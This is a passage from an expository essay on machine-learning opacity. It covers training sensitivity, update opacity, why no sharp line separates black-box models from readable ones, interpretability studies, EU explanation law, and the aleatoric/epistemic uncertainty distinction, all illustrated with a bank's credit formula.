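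Stein and Raidl compare training to what natural scientists call complex systems, such as the weather or an ecosystem. In this comparison, the weights at any moment are the system's state, the learning algorithm determines how that state changes, and the training data are its environment. They argue that training shares three features with these systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

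A simple equation that biologists use for population growth shows the first of these. If one generation is a fraction x of the maximum size, the next is 4x(1 − x). A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996.

The method of choosing a neural network's random starting weights can have a large effect on how well it learns. Stein and Raidl's main example is a 2010 experiment by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio. The curve that each unit applies to its input is nearly flat at the extremes, so a unit that starts there hardly responds to changes in its input. Training adjusts weights in proportion to that response, so the weights around such a unit barely move. Glorot and Bengio drew the starting weights evenly from a range and changed only the width of the range. With one common type of curve, this changed the error rate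 on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned its task with one method of drawing the weights but not with another.

Stein and Raidl conclude that engineers often have to guess at good starting weights because they can't foresee the consequences. This is fair, but both of these older papers also recommended better ways to choose the weights, so studying how sensitive training is to its starting point made training somewhat less confusing.

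Feedback arises because every weight's next step depends on the others. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error for that weight

The slope is how quickly the error would rise if this weight alone increased. The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights in a row, so its prediction is w₁ × w₂ × input. If the input and the right answer are both 1, and the error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the slope for w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂. With both weights at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises w₁ to 0.575. If w₂ is 2 instead, the prediction is already right and w₁ stays at 0.5. The change in w₁ therefore depends on w₂ as well as on the data. In a real network, the change in each weight depends on millions of other weights, which are all changing too.

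This network's final weights also depend on their starting values. If both weights start at 0.01, training moves them towards 1. If both start at −0.01, they move towards −1, which gives the same predictions. If both start at exactly zero, the slopes are zero and training never changes them.

According to Stein and Raidl, feedback is probably one reason why nobody has a useful theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks. Researchers have to generalize from experiments instead. They may design these experiments to favour a method they want to promote, measure only performance, or trust statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published results were not reproducible.

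What a network learns depends partly on the content of its training data. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues varied how closely the labels in an image collection matched the images, and this affected both how fast a network learned and how well it did on new images. The order of the data also matters, though less obviously. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognize rectangles, ellipses and triangles, sometimes starting with easier shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles). The network's final performance depended on whether training began with the easier shapes and on when it moved to the harder ones. Hacohen and Weinshall found in 2019 that such choices also affect how quickly a network learns.

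Stein and Raidl cite a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in which altering a single training image, too slightly for anyone to see, changed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Someone comparing the two sets of training data by eye would have had no reason to expect different results.

Stein and Raidl infer that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning, not from human cognitive limits. Some of it may be irreducible, because a learning process without these features would be a different kind of process. Søgaard's test suggests a more cautious conclusion. The network with two weights has feedback and depends on its starting point, yet anyone who knows some algebra can understand how it learns. The logistic regression behind the bank's formula also has feedback when gradient descent sets its parameters, but training approaches the same solution from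 any starting point. These features seem to make learning opaque when there are also too many weights and cases for a person to keep track of, so human limits are still part of the explanation.

### Updating a model that is already in use

Training often continues after people have started to rely on a model. An accurate model can get worse when, for example, a hospital's patients change or new software records their data differently. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data, either occasionally or continuously. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that this retraining creates a new form of inference opacity called update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

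In one of his examples, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is the same in every relevant way, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She can't assume that the newer version is right, because an update that improves a model overall can still make it worse for some patients. In another example, she works at two hospitals that each update the same system with their own data, and similar patients get different diagnoses at the two hospitals.

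The doctor has also learned from experience when to trust the system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which the combined performance of people and a model dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as the people adjusted. The same study proposed a way to measure how disruptive an update is:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

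Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right about 950. If the new version is still right about 870 of the original 900, compatibility is about 97%. The new version is more accurate, but it is wrong about 30 patients for whom the doctor could rely on the old one, and the compatibility score doesn't show why.

Existing explanation methods do not help much. A saliency map shows what matters to the current version of a model but not what has changed since the previous one. Hatherley suggests explanations that compare two versions directly. Like other post-hoc explanations, these would be approximations, and they would give busy doctors more to read. Cards listing the changes after each update would describe the model in general, so they probably would not explain why one patient's diagnosis changed.

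Readable models have much less update opacity. If the bank retrains its formula and the parameter for missed payments falls from 0.8 to 0.7, a loan officer who has both versions can see why an applicant with two missed payments now gets a lower estimate. She may not know why the new data had this effect, but she can say exactly how the model changed. An expert who compared two versions of a large network might find that every weight had moved slightly and still not understand why its outputs had changed. If experts understood both versions, little update opacity would remain, so Hatherley seems right to treat it as a type of inference opacity.

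### One architecture, models of different opacity

Architecture alone does not determine how opaque a model is, although people commonly call neural networks black boxes and decision trees transparent. The best evidence comes from two small transformers with the same architecture that Drori trained on the same collection of simple stories, forcing about 98% of the weights in one of them to be zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable rules for 9.6% of the sparse model's nonzero weights and for only 1.5% of the dense model's weights. This comparison is fairer than the one between OpenAI's model and Pythia, which learned from different kinds of text. Training determined which weights stayed nonzero, though the pattern of zeros could be counted as part of the architecture.

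The modular addition networks show that opacity can change within a single training run. Early on, the network has memorized its sums, and a list of them may be the best account of what it does. After grokking, the same network, with the same number of weights, follows a method that can be described in a paragraph. The method can also depend on the training settings, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports earlier findings that changing them produced different circuits for the same task.

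Architecture still limits how opaque a model can become. The bank's formula has only three parameters and two familiar inputs, so no training data could make it opaque. A decision tree limited to three questions will also stay readable, but one without that limit can grow too large for anyone to understand. Large networks can vary much more in how hard they are to understand after training, and their architecture alone does not determine this.

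## Why no sharp line separates black boxes from other models

Hardly anyone would call the bank's three-parameter formula a black box, and most people would use the term for a network with billions of weights. There is no agreed point between them at which a model becomes a black box, partly because models usually become gradually harder to understand, which makes any cut-off somewhat arbitrary. People also judge models by several criteria that can conflict, so even an exact cut-off on one criterion would not settle the others.

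### Adding one feature at a time

Suppose the bank adds one feature a month to its formula. A loan officer working by hand takes about ten seconds for each multiplication, each addition and the final conversion to a probability. Every new feature brings one more multiplication and one more addition, so with n features:

time for one prediction = 20n + 10 seconds

The calculation takes 50 seconds with two features and nearly three hours with 500. The officer could follow the model at the start but can't at the end, and it is hard to say in which month that changed. The 61st feature adds 20 seconds to a calculation that already took 20 minutes, so it would be odd to say that this feature turned a readable model into a black box.

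Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Similarly, if a formula with two features is readable, and adding one feature never makes a readable formula unreadable, then a formula with 500 features must be readable too. It isn't, so something in the argument is wrong, but nobody can say which added feature makes the formula unreadable.

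The bank could choose a time limit for each prediction. Five minutes would allow a formula with up to 14 features, and an hour would allow up to 179. A rule like this could be useful, but the limit would reflect how much of the officer's time the bank is willing to pay for, not a change in the formula when it gains a 15th feature.

A forest also becomes harder to explain gradually, but how quickly depends on what the officer wants to know. Suppose each tree has eight endpoints. To explain one refusal, she follows one branch in each tree and counts the votes, so each new tree adds the same small amount of work. To explain how the forest treats applicants in general, she has to consider how the trees combine. Two trees can divide applicants into as many as 64 groups, three into 512, and ten into more than a billion. (Some groups will be empty because their conditions contradict each other,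 such as an income both above and below 50.) She might be able to explain a single refusal by ten trees but not how three trees treat applicants in general. Even though the number of groups rises much faster, there is no obvious place to draw a line, since people could reasonably disagree about whether 64 groups are too many.

The type of model doesn't sharply separate black boxes from other models either. Researchers often call decision trees and linear models interpretable, but these models also become harder to interpret as the problem gets more complex, for example when the data have more dimensions (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*).

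Some steps are bigger than others. If the bank adds total debt to its formula, the parameter for missed payments may shrink or change sign, because people with large debts also tend to miss payments. The formula would then be noticeably harder to explain. But the officer could still calculate a prediction in just over a minute, so even this step would not clearly make the formula a black box.

### When the criteria disagree

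No single line separates black boxes from other models, because a model can meet one criterion and fail another. This would be true even if everyone agreed on an exact cut-off for each criterion, such as five minutes for working through a prediction.

The table below compares six models as an outsider would see them. We assume that the bank has published the first three but has not yet tested them on new loans. The three-rule list predicts arrests, and a court is keeping it secret. The decoded network adds numbers modulo 113.

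| Model | Can an outsider see it? | Can a person work through one prediction by hand? | Do experts know how training produced it? | Is there evidence that it is reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's formula | Yes | Yes, in under a minute | Yes, training has a single best answer | Not yet |
| 500-feature regression | Yes | No, it takes nearly three hours | Mostly, though overlapping features can share weight in many ways | Not yet |
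| 1,000-tree forest | Yes | No, it takes 5,000 questions if each tree asks five | Partly, if someone saved the random choices | Not yet |
| Secret three-rule list | No | Yes, for anyone who has it | Yes, the algorithm proves that no other list it could build scores better on the training data | Yes, but lists of this kind are wrong about one person in three |
| Decoded small network | Yes | Not from its weights, but the method it learned is short | Partly, and researchers still study why training finds this method | Yes, a computer can check all 12,769 sums |
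| Open-weight language model | The weights, but often not the training data | No | No | It varies with the task |

The secret list is the only clear black box in the table if black boxes are defined by access, but it is one of the two most readable models if the criterion is simulatability. The bank's formula is easy to follow, but so far nobody knows how often it is right. Nobody would want to run the decoded network's weights by hand, but anyone with a computer can find out exactly how reliable it is.

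Combining the four criteria doesn't help much. If failing any one test makes a model a black box, even the bank's formula is a black box until somebody tests it. If a model has to fail all four, none of the six models is a black box, because even the language model's weights are public. Any rule between these extremes would require deciding how much secrecy counts compared with, for example, a lack of testing, and the definitions provide no way to decide that.

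*When is a model a black box?*, a short blog post from Systems Forecasting, uses scientific and financial models to illustrate the problem. A simulation of a tumour or a heart may contain hundreds of equations and parameters. Anyone with the program can inspect its parts, each of which describes a plausible process, but the whole is too large for people to understand or check for errors. A hedge fund's trading algorithm may be quite simple, but the fund keeps it secret. The post calls both black boxes, along with models based on machine learning, but an outsider trying to understand them would need something different in each case.

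Engineers also speak of grey-box models, which take part of their structure from theory and fit the rest to data. This usage is unrelated to the grey-box access that some auditors get. To predict how fast a ball falls, for instance, an engineer can take the equation for gravity and air resistance from physics and estimate the ball's drag from measurements. In the same usage, a white-box model comes entirely from theory, while a black-box model assumes no particular form and is fitted entirely to data. By these definitions almost every model is grey-box, since few theories supply every number and almost every method of learning from data assumes something about the form of the answer.

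This scale is also gradual, but it measures where a model's structure came from, not whether anyone can understand the model. The heart simulation is close to white because its equations describe physical processes, although it is far too big to understand. The bank's formula is a much darker grey because no theory of borrowing implies that each missed payment should add the same amount to the log-odds, yet it is the easiest model in the table to read.

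### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

Human judgments of readability vary, so some computer scientists have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) ask how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. They consider only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

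Their questions are easiest to see in a small example (invented here). Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 3 points or more:

points = 3 × missed payment + 2 × no savings + 1 × moved recently − 2 × long-standing customer

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A new customer who missed a payment, has no savings and moved recently gets 6 points, so the bank refuses her.

She might ask for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. No single change would have been enough, because the largest would have removed only 3 of her 6 points. If she had had savings and no missed payment, those two changes would have reversed it by leaving her with 1 point.

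She might instead ask for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. The missed payment and the lack of savings give 5 points, and the other two facts could remove at most 2, so the first two are what Barceló and colleagues call a sufficient reason. The missed payment alone is not sufficient, because the bank would accept a long-standing customer who had missed a payment but had savings.

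A third question is how many applicants who share a fact get the same answer. For applicants who missed a payment, the other three facts can combine in eight ways, and the bank refuses the applicant in six of them.

With four inputs, a computer can answer all of these questions by trying the 16 possible applicants. With 50 inputs there are more than a quadrillion, so it matters whether there is a shortcut. For the point score, the computer can answer the first question by ranking the applicant's facts by how much each contributes to the decision, then reversing them in that order until the decision changes. For neural networks, nobody has found a shortcut that always works, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

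The table gives the results, including those for the question of whether a particular set of facts is a sufficient reason. "Fast" means that there is a method whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method is known and most experts doubt that one exists.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
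| What is the smallest sufficient reason for it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many applicants with these facts get this answer? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of problems for that type. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than networks on all four questions, and linear models are more interpretable than networks on three. This supports the common belief that networks are the least interpretable of the three types. It doesn't settle whether trees are more interpretable than linear models, since each is more interpretable than the other on one question.

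Some of the hardness results also depend on details that seem to have little to do with readability. Counting applicants is hard for linear models only if the weights can have many digits. It is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, like those in the point score, and a computer can quickly get a good approximate count for any linear model. Neither exception applies to networks.

Barceló and colleagues also show that deeper networks can be harder to explain than shallower ones, given a kind of assumption that is widely accepted in complexity theory but unproven. For networks whose weights don't have too many digits, finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's output is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The theorem doesn't establish whether 7 layers are harder than 6, or whether 20 are closer to 6 or to 36, so it doesn't give a depth at which to draw a line.

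*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), by Bassan and colleagues, extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic, again for trees, linear models and neural networks. It points out that the connection between a model's local and global interpretability is not always evident. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to ensembles, which combine many smaller models, as a forest does.

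Bassan and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a test in which a model is interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently, and otherwise is not. This would give a sharp line, but only between types of model, because the test concerns how the work grows as models get bigger, and a particular model has only one size. A neural network with four yes-or-no inputs belongs to the "hard" type, although a person could try all 16 possible inputs by hand.

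The results are also about the worst case, so a question counts as hard for neural networks if it is hard for some of them, even if it isn't for most of the networks people use. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for the features that make models difficult in practice.

The biggest problem is that what is easy for a computer may be hard for a person, and the reverse. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a 500-feature linear model almost instantly, but if that reason consists of 200 facts, the applicant will learn very little from it. For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for a computer in general, but a loan officer can read out the answers on the applicant's branch. These answers are always a sufficient reason, though perhaps not the smallest, and they would be enough for most applicants.

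Barceló and colleagues present their results as a comparison between a formal measure and popular beliefs about interpretability. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer directly to people. The comparison is useful because it gives those beliefs some support that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it can't replace finding out what people understand.

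### Counting steps

A simpler measure is a count, such as the number of rules, features or calculations in a model. CORELS, which produced the three-rule list, uses a count when it adds a fixed penalty for each rule. These counts are exact, but they are useful measures of readability only if they predict how well people understand the model.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 people recruited online, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units in its middle layer. People saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with step-by-step arithmetic. The models used invented data with two, three or five inputs,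 so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

People first worked out a model's answer for one set of inputs. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, this time without giving them blanks to fill in as they redid the calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on both tasks.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
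|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues count a model as locally interpretable if people do better than chance on both tasks. The tree and the regression passed, but the network failed because 54% was not significantly better than chance.

This line is definite, but which side a model falls on depends partly on the size of the experiment. The researchers adjusted their results for the 28 statistical tests they considered. Without the adjustment, the probability of getting a result at least this far from 50% by chance would have been about 3%, low enough to count as significant in many studies. If ten times as many people had taken part and 54% had again been right, the network would have passed easily. Passing is also not very impressive, since more than a third of the answers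 for the regression were wrong, even with a worksheet and at most five inputs.

The researchers also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. People took longer on models with more operations, and a few spent over half an hour on the network. The trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, the closest any of this research comes to a numerical threshold. But only the networks needed that many, so the researchers can't tell whether the number of operations or something else about networks caused the difficulty.

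A limit of 100 operations would also give strange results for trees. In one of their examples, reaching an answer takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten, which is three per question plus two. At that rate, the balanced tree with a million endpoints would need only about 62 operations for its 20 questions. It would fall within the limit, although nobody could take in the whole tree. Even for one tree, the count depends on the applicant.

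Other counts have had mixed results. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Isaac Lage and others, each with 150 people, on models made of sets of rules. More complex rules made people slower, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. In a separate study of decision trees, Lage's team found that the best measure to optimize, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied by dataset. Counts are probably more useful for comparing two versions of the same model on the same task than for deciding whether a model is a black box.

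### Showing people the model

If readability separates black boxes from other models, people should do better when they can see how a model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses before each experiment.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Half of those with a model could see its formula, and the rest could see only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that, with one planned exception, the predictions were the same whichever version people saw. Differences in behavior would therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

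For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. As the researchers had expected, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the full eight-feature formula guessed worse than people who saw no formula, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

People followed the two-feature model, whose formula they could see, no more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, although most would have done better to accept its predictions. Seeing a formula also made some mistakes harder to notice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

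The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw a model, and those who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, half of the 800 people saw a warning about the unusual layout. Without the warning, the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but with the warning there was no significant difference. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

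The participants were members of the public using a simple model of apartment prices, and experts might react differently. Although the formula hindered participants as they priced apartments, it helped the researchers look for the model's weaknesses. They could see from it that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which is how they came up with the three-bathroom apartment.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models usually called interpretable with models usually called black boxes. It reports two studies of 168 people each. One, with school staff, used models that predicted whether a student would fail. The other, with people who worked in real estate, used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

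Each person saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest. Some of the forests came with explanations from SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. People had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house, then pick the feature that most influenced its predictions overall.

On average, people did about as well with the forests as with the interpretable models, with no significant difference on either task. School staff scored highest at anticipating the answer when they used the forest without a SHAP explanation. People scored lowest on the second task with the decision tree, because they often chose the feature in its first question even when another feature mattered more. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

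But the forests in this study were not very black. Everyone saw a list of how important each feature was to the model overall, so even people with the bare forest had a kind of explanation. The second task also confused some participants, who chose the most important feature for the particular house or student instead. And a lack of significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups of models are equally easy to understand, especially since Bell and colleagues did find significant differences between individual types. (They give conflicting accounts of whether people found the interpretable models more confusing.)

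Decision trees came first in Slack's experiment and last on one of the tasks in Bell's. The results are compatible because a flow chart makes it easy to find one answer but hard to see which question matters most over all cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that people's behavior, rather than designers' intuitions, should determine whether a model is interpretable. That is good advice, but it probably won't produce a single threshold between black boxes and other models, since a model can be easy to use for one task and hard for another.

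### Official categories and clear cases

Researchers and officials still need to sort models into groups. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. People write the rules of a hand-coded system, while glass-box and black-box systems learn theirs from data. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are black boxes that can do many tasks, and agentic systems can also pursue goals and act on their own.

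The typology separates systems only when the difference matters for public values, such as whether citizens can contest a decision. One of its glass boxes is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool is a logistic regression, so auditors can see from its coefficients what raises a family's score. The typology's examples of black boxes include random forests and deep neural networks.

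Rystrøm and colleagues define a glass box as a learned system whose logic experts can meaningfully inspect. They say that the exact boundary "lies on a spectrum", and that a regression with thousands of variables can easily exceed human limits. Their examples and their definition can therefore lead to different classifications of the same model. A forest of three short trees is a black box according to the examples but a glass box according to the definition. The definition seems the better guide because it refers to what an auditor can do with the model.

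The five groups are also not ordered by readability. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a hand-coded system with thousands of overlapping rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and when the systems failed, the cause was typically a mistake in the rules. Someone who lost benefits because of such a mistake might have found the system as baffling as a neural network, even though the two belong to different groups.

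Defenders of the term "black box" can reply that most useful words are vague. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but most professional basketball players are tall. Similarly, a large language model can be a clear case of a black box and the bank's formula a clear case of a readable model, even if people disagree about a regression with 61 features. Rystrøm and colleagues can therefore use their categories without saying exactly where one ends.

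This is a good reply to the argument from gradual change, but it doesn't help when the criteria conflict. The secret three-rule list is clearly a black box if the term means that outsiders can't see the model, and clearly not one if it means that nobody could understand it. The list isn't a borderline case, because the term here is ambiguous rather than vague. In the same way, more accurate scales won't settle an argument about whether a heavy white suitcase is light until both people agree on whether they mean its weight or its colour. Anyone who calls a model a black box can avoid most of this trouble by saying which criterion they mean and for whom the model meets it.

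EU law largely avoids the problem by requiring explanations without defining black boxes. Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Once it applies, providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers will also have to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. The article does this without banning neural networks or exempting short formulas. "Transparent enough" is vague too, but it ties the requirement to a particular audience and purpose.

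An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Slack and colleagues noted in 2019 that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

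The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. It said that a complex mathematical formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims the details are a trade secret must give them to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The right applies whether or not the model is a black box, so a bank with a readable formula also has to explain its decisions, and publishing the formula may not be enough.

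The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the first question that Barceló and colleagues ask. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 15%. The applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 has a probability of 17%, so the bank turns her down. The bank can work out with a little algebra that it would have accepted her with an income of about 44,500, or with one fewer missed payment. If it used a large network, it would have to try many altered applications, and it might miss the smallest change that would have been enough.

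## Statistical uncertainty in readable and unreadable models

The applicant with two missed payments can check how the bank arrived at her 17%. But that figure is an estimate, and a model trained on different past loans might have put her below the 15% cut-off.

Statisticians describe this with a standard error, which is roughly how much an estimate would vary if the bank could start again with new batches of loans. Suppose the 0.8 for missed payments has a standard error of 0.2. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.41 to 1.19. If the other two parameters stay as they are, the ends of that range give:

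low end: −2 + 0.41 × 2 − 0.03 × 40 = −2.38, a probability of about 8%

high end: −2 + 1.19 × 2 − 0.03 × 40 = −0.82, a probability of about 31%

The bank's records are therefore compatible with a fairly safe borrower and with a rather risky one. (A full calculation would also allow for errors in the other two parameters, which could make the range wider or narrower.)

The range depends on the applicant. For someone with the same income and no missed payments, the 0.8 drops out of the sum, so an error in it makes no difference. For someone with five missed payments, the range is 24% to 94%. With four times as many old loans, the standard error would fall to about 0.1, and the range for the applicant with two missed payments would shrink to between 12% and 23%, which still includes the cut-off.

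However many old loans the bank studied, it could not know whether this particular applicant will repay. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, even someone who knew the probabilities perfectly would still face randomness in the outcomes.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

For a yes-or-no outcome, a short formula separates doubt about the outcome from doubt about the probability. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the probability of default is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Now suppose the bank has several candidate values for p and does not know which is right. If p̄ is their average, then:

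p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over the candidates, and Var(p) is the average squared distance of the candidates from p̄. The first equals p̄ minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus p̄², so they add up to p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1 − p̄). *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to measure total uncertainty, E[p(1 − p)] to measure the aleatoric part, and Var(p) to measure the epistemic part.

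Suppose the bank has three equally credible models, which give an applicant probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

| Prediction p | p(1 − p) | Squared distance from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Average: 0.2 | 0.1533 | 0.0067 |

The total uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, of which 0.1533, or about 96%, is aleatoric, although one model's estimate is three times another's. The remaining 0.0067, or about 4%, can still matter a great deal to the applicant, because with a cut-off of 15% one model would accept her and the other two would refuse her.

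This calculation doesn't depend on how the models work, so the answer would be the same whether the three predictions came from three versions of the bank's formula or from three large networks.

The formula covers only the uncertainty that the list of candidates represents. Predictions can also be wrong for other reasons, such as measurement error. If the applicant's real income is 35,000 and not the 40,000 on her form, the bank's formula should have given her 19%. Sale and colleagues count such errors, along with the effects of unrecorded variables, as aleatoric.

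The model may also have the wrong form. The bank's formula assumes that every missed payment adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the third missed payment is a much worse sign than the first, data from more loans will narrow the range around an answer that is still wrong. All three candidate models could share this mistake, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that they are right.

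The population can change too. A formula that the bank fitted to loans from prosperous years may fail in a recession, even if every standard error was correct when the analysts calculated it. In the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue that uncertainty about the domain belongs beside the aleatoric and epistemic kinds as a third source. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds doubt about whether the analyst is looking at the right quantity at all. A bank might predict defaults very well when what it really wants to know is which customers a loan would harm. (Link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is used to explain, is different again.)

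### The dispute over the two kinds

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduced many researchers to the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty. Since 2025, several papers have questioned whether the distinction is well defined.

The standard example, a fair coin toss, can be classified either way. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), no extra context or training data would let a language model predict the toss better than 50%, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) in effect argues that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could do better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Each is right under its own assumptions, since only the second includes the coin's physical state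 in the problem. Likewise, uncertainty that looks irreducible when the bank uses two inputs may shrink if it also records applicants' savings.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought on uncertainty and argue that their definitions conflict even in toy examples. Suppose a learner has narrowed an applicant's probability of default to two candidates, 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the candidates, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of candidates left, it is close to zero, because the learner has ruled out everything in between. If it means distance from familiar cases, it depends on how many similar applicants were in the data.

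The variance formula agrees with the first school. If 0 and 1 have equal weight, the total uncertainty is 0.25 and all of it is epistemic. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally credible, the total is still 0.25, but only a third of it (0.083) is epistemic and the remaining 0.167 is aleatoric. Many people would call the second case complete ignorance and require a measure to give it the most epistemic uncertainty. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not meet this requirement, but they describe the requirement as controversial.

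Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar conflict over aleatoric uncertainty. If an analyst fits a straight line to curved data, some error will remain however much data she collects. One school of thought calls this error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while another disagrees because a curve could.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the most common definition. The proof uses an artificial case that can be restated as a loan problem. Suppose the bank has lent only to employees, whose defaults are as random as coin tosses. Self-employed applicants either all default or all repay, depending on some fact the bank doesn't know, and it considers both equally likely. The outcome of one loan to a self-employed applicant would reveal which is true. The usual measure counts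 all of the uncertainty about these applicants as epistemic, because anyone who knew the fact would have none. But the usual definition says that more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, and here more loans to employees would not reduce it.

Young therefore proposes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from somewhere else can reduce. This correction seems useful, since epistemic uncertainty can still be defined as the part that more data can reduce only if "more data" includes new kinds of data.

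The experimental evidence is mixed. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and others, in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. When two estimates are this closely correlated, the second adds little information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Tomov and others that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when aleatoric uncertainty is nontrivial.

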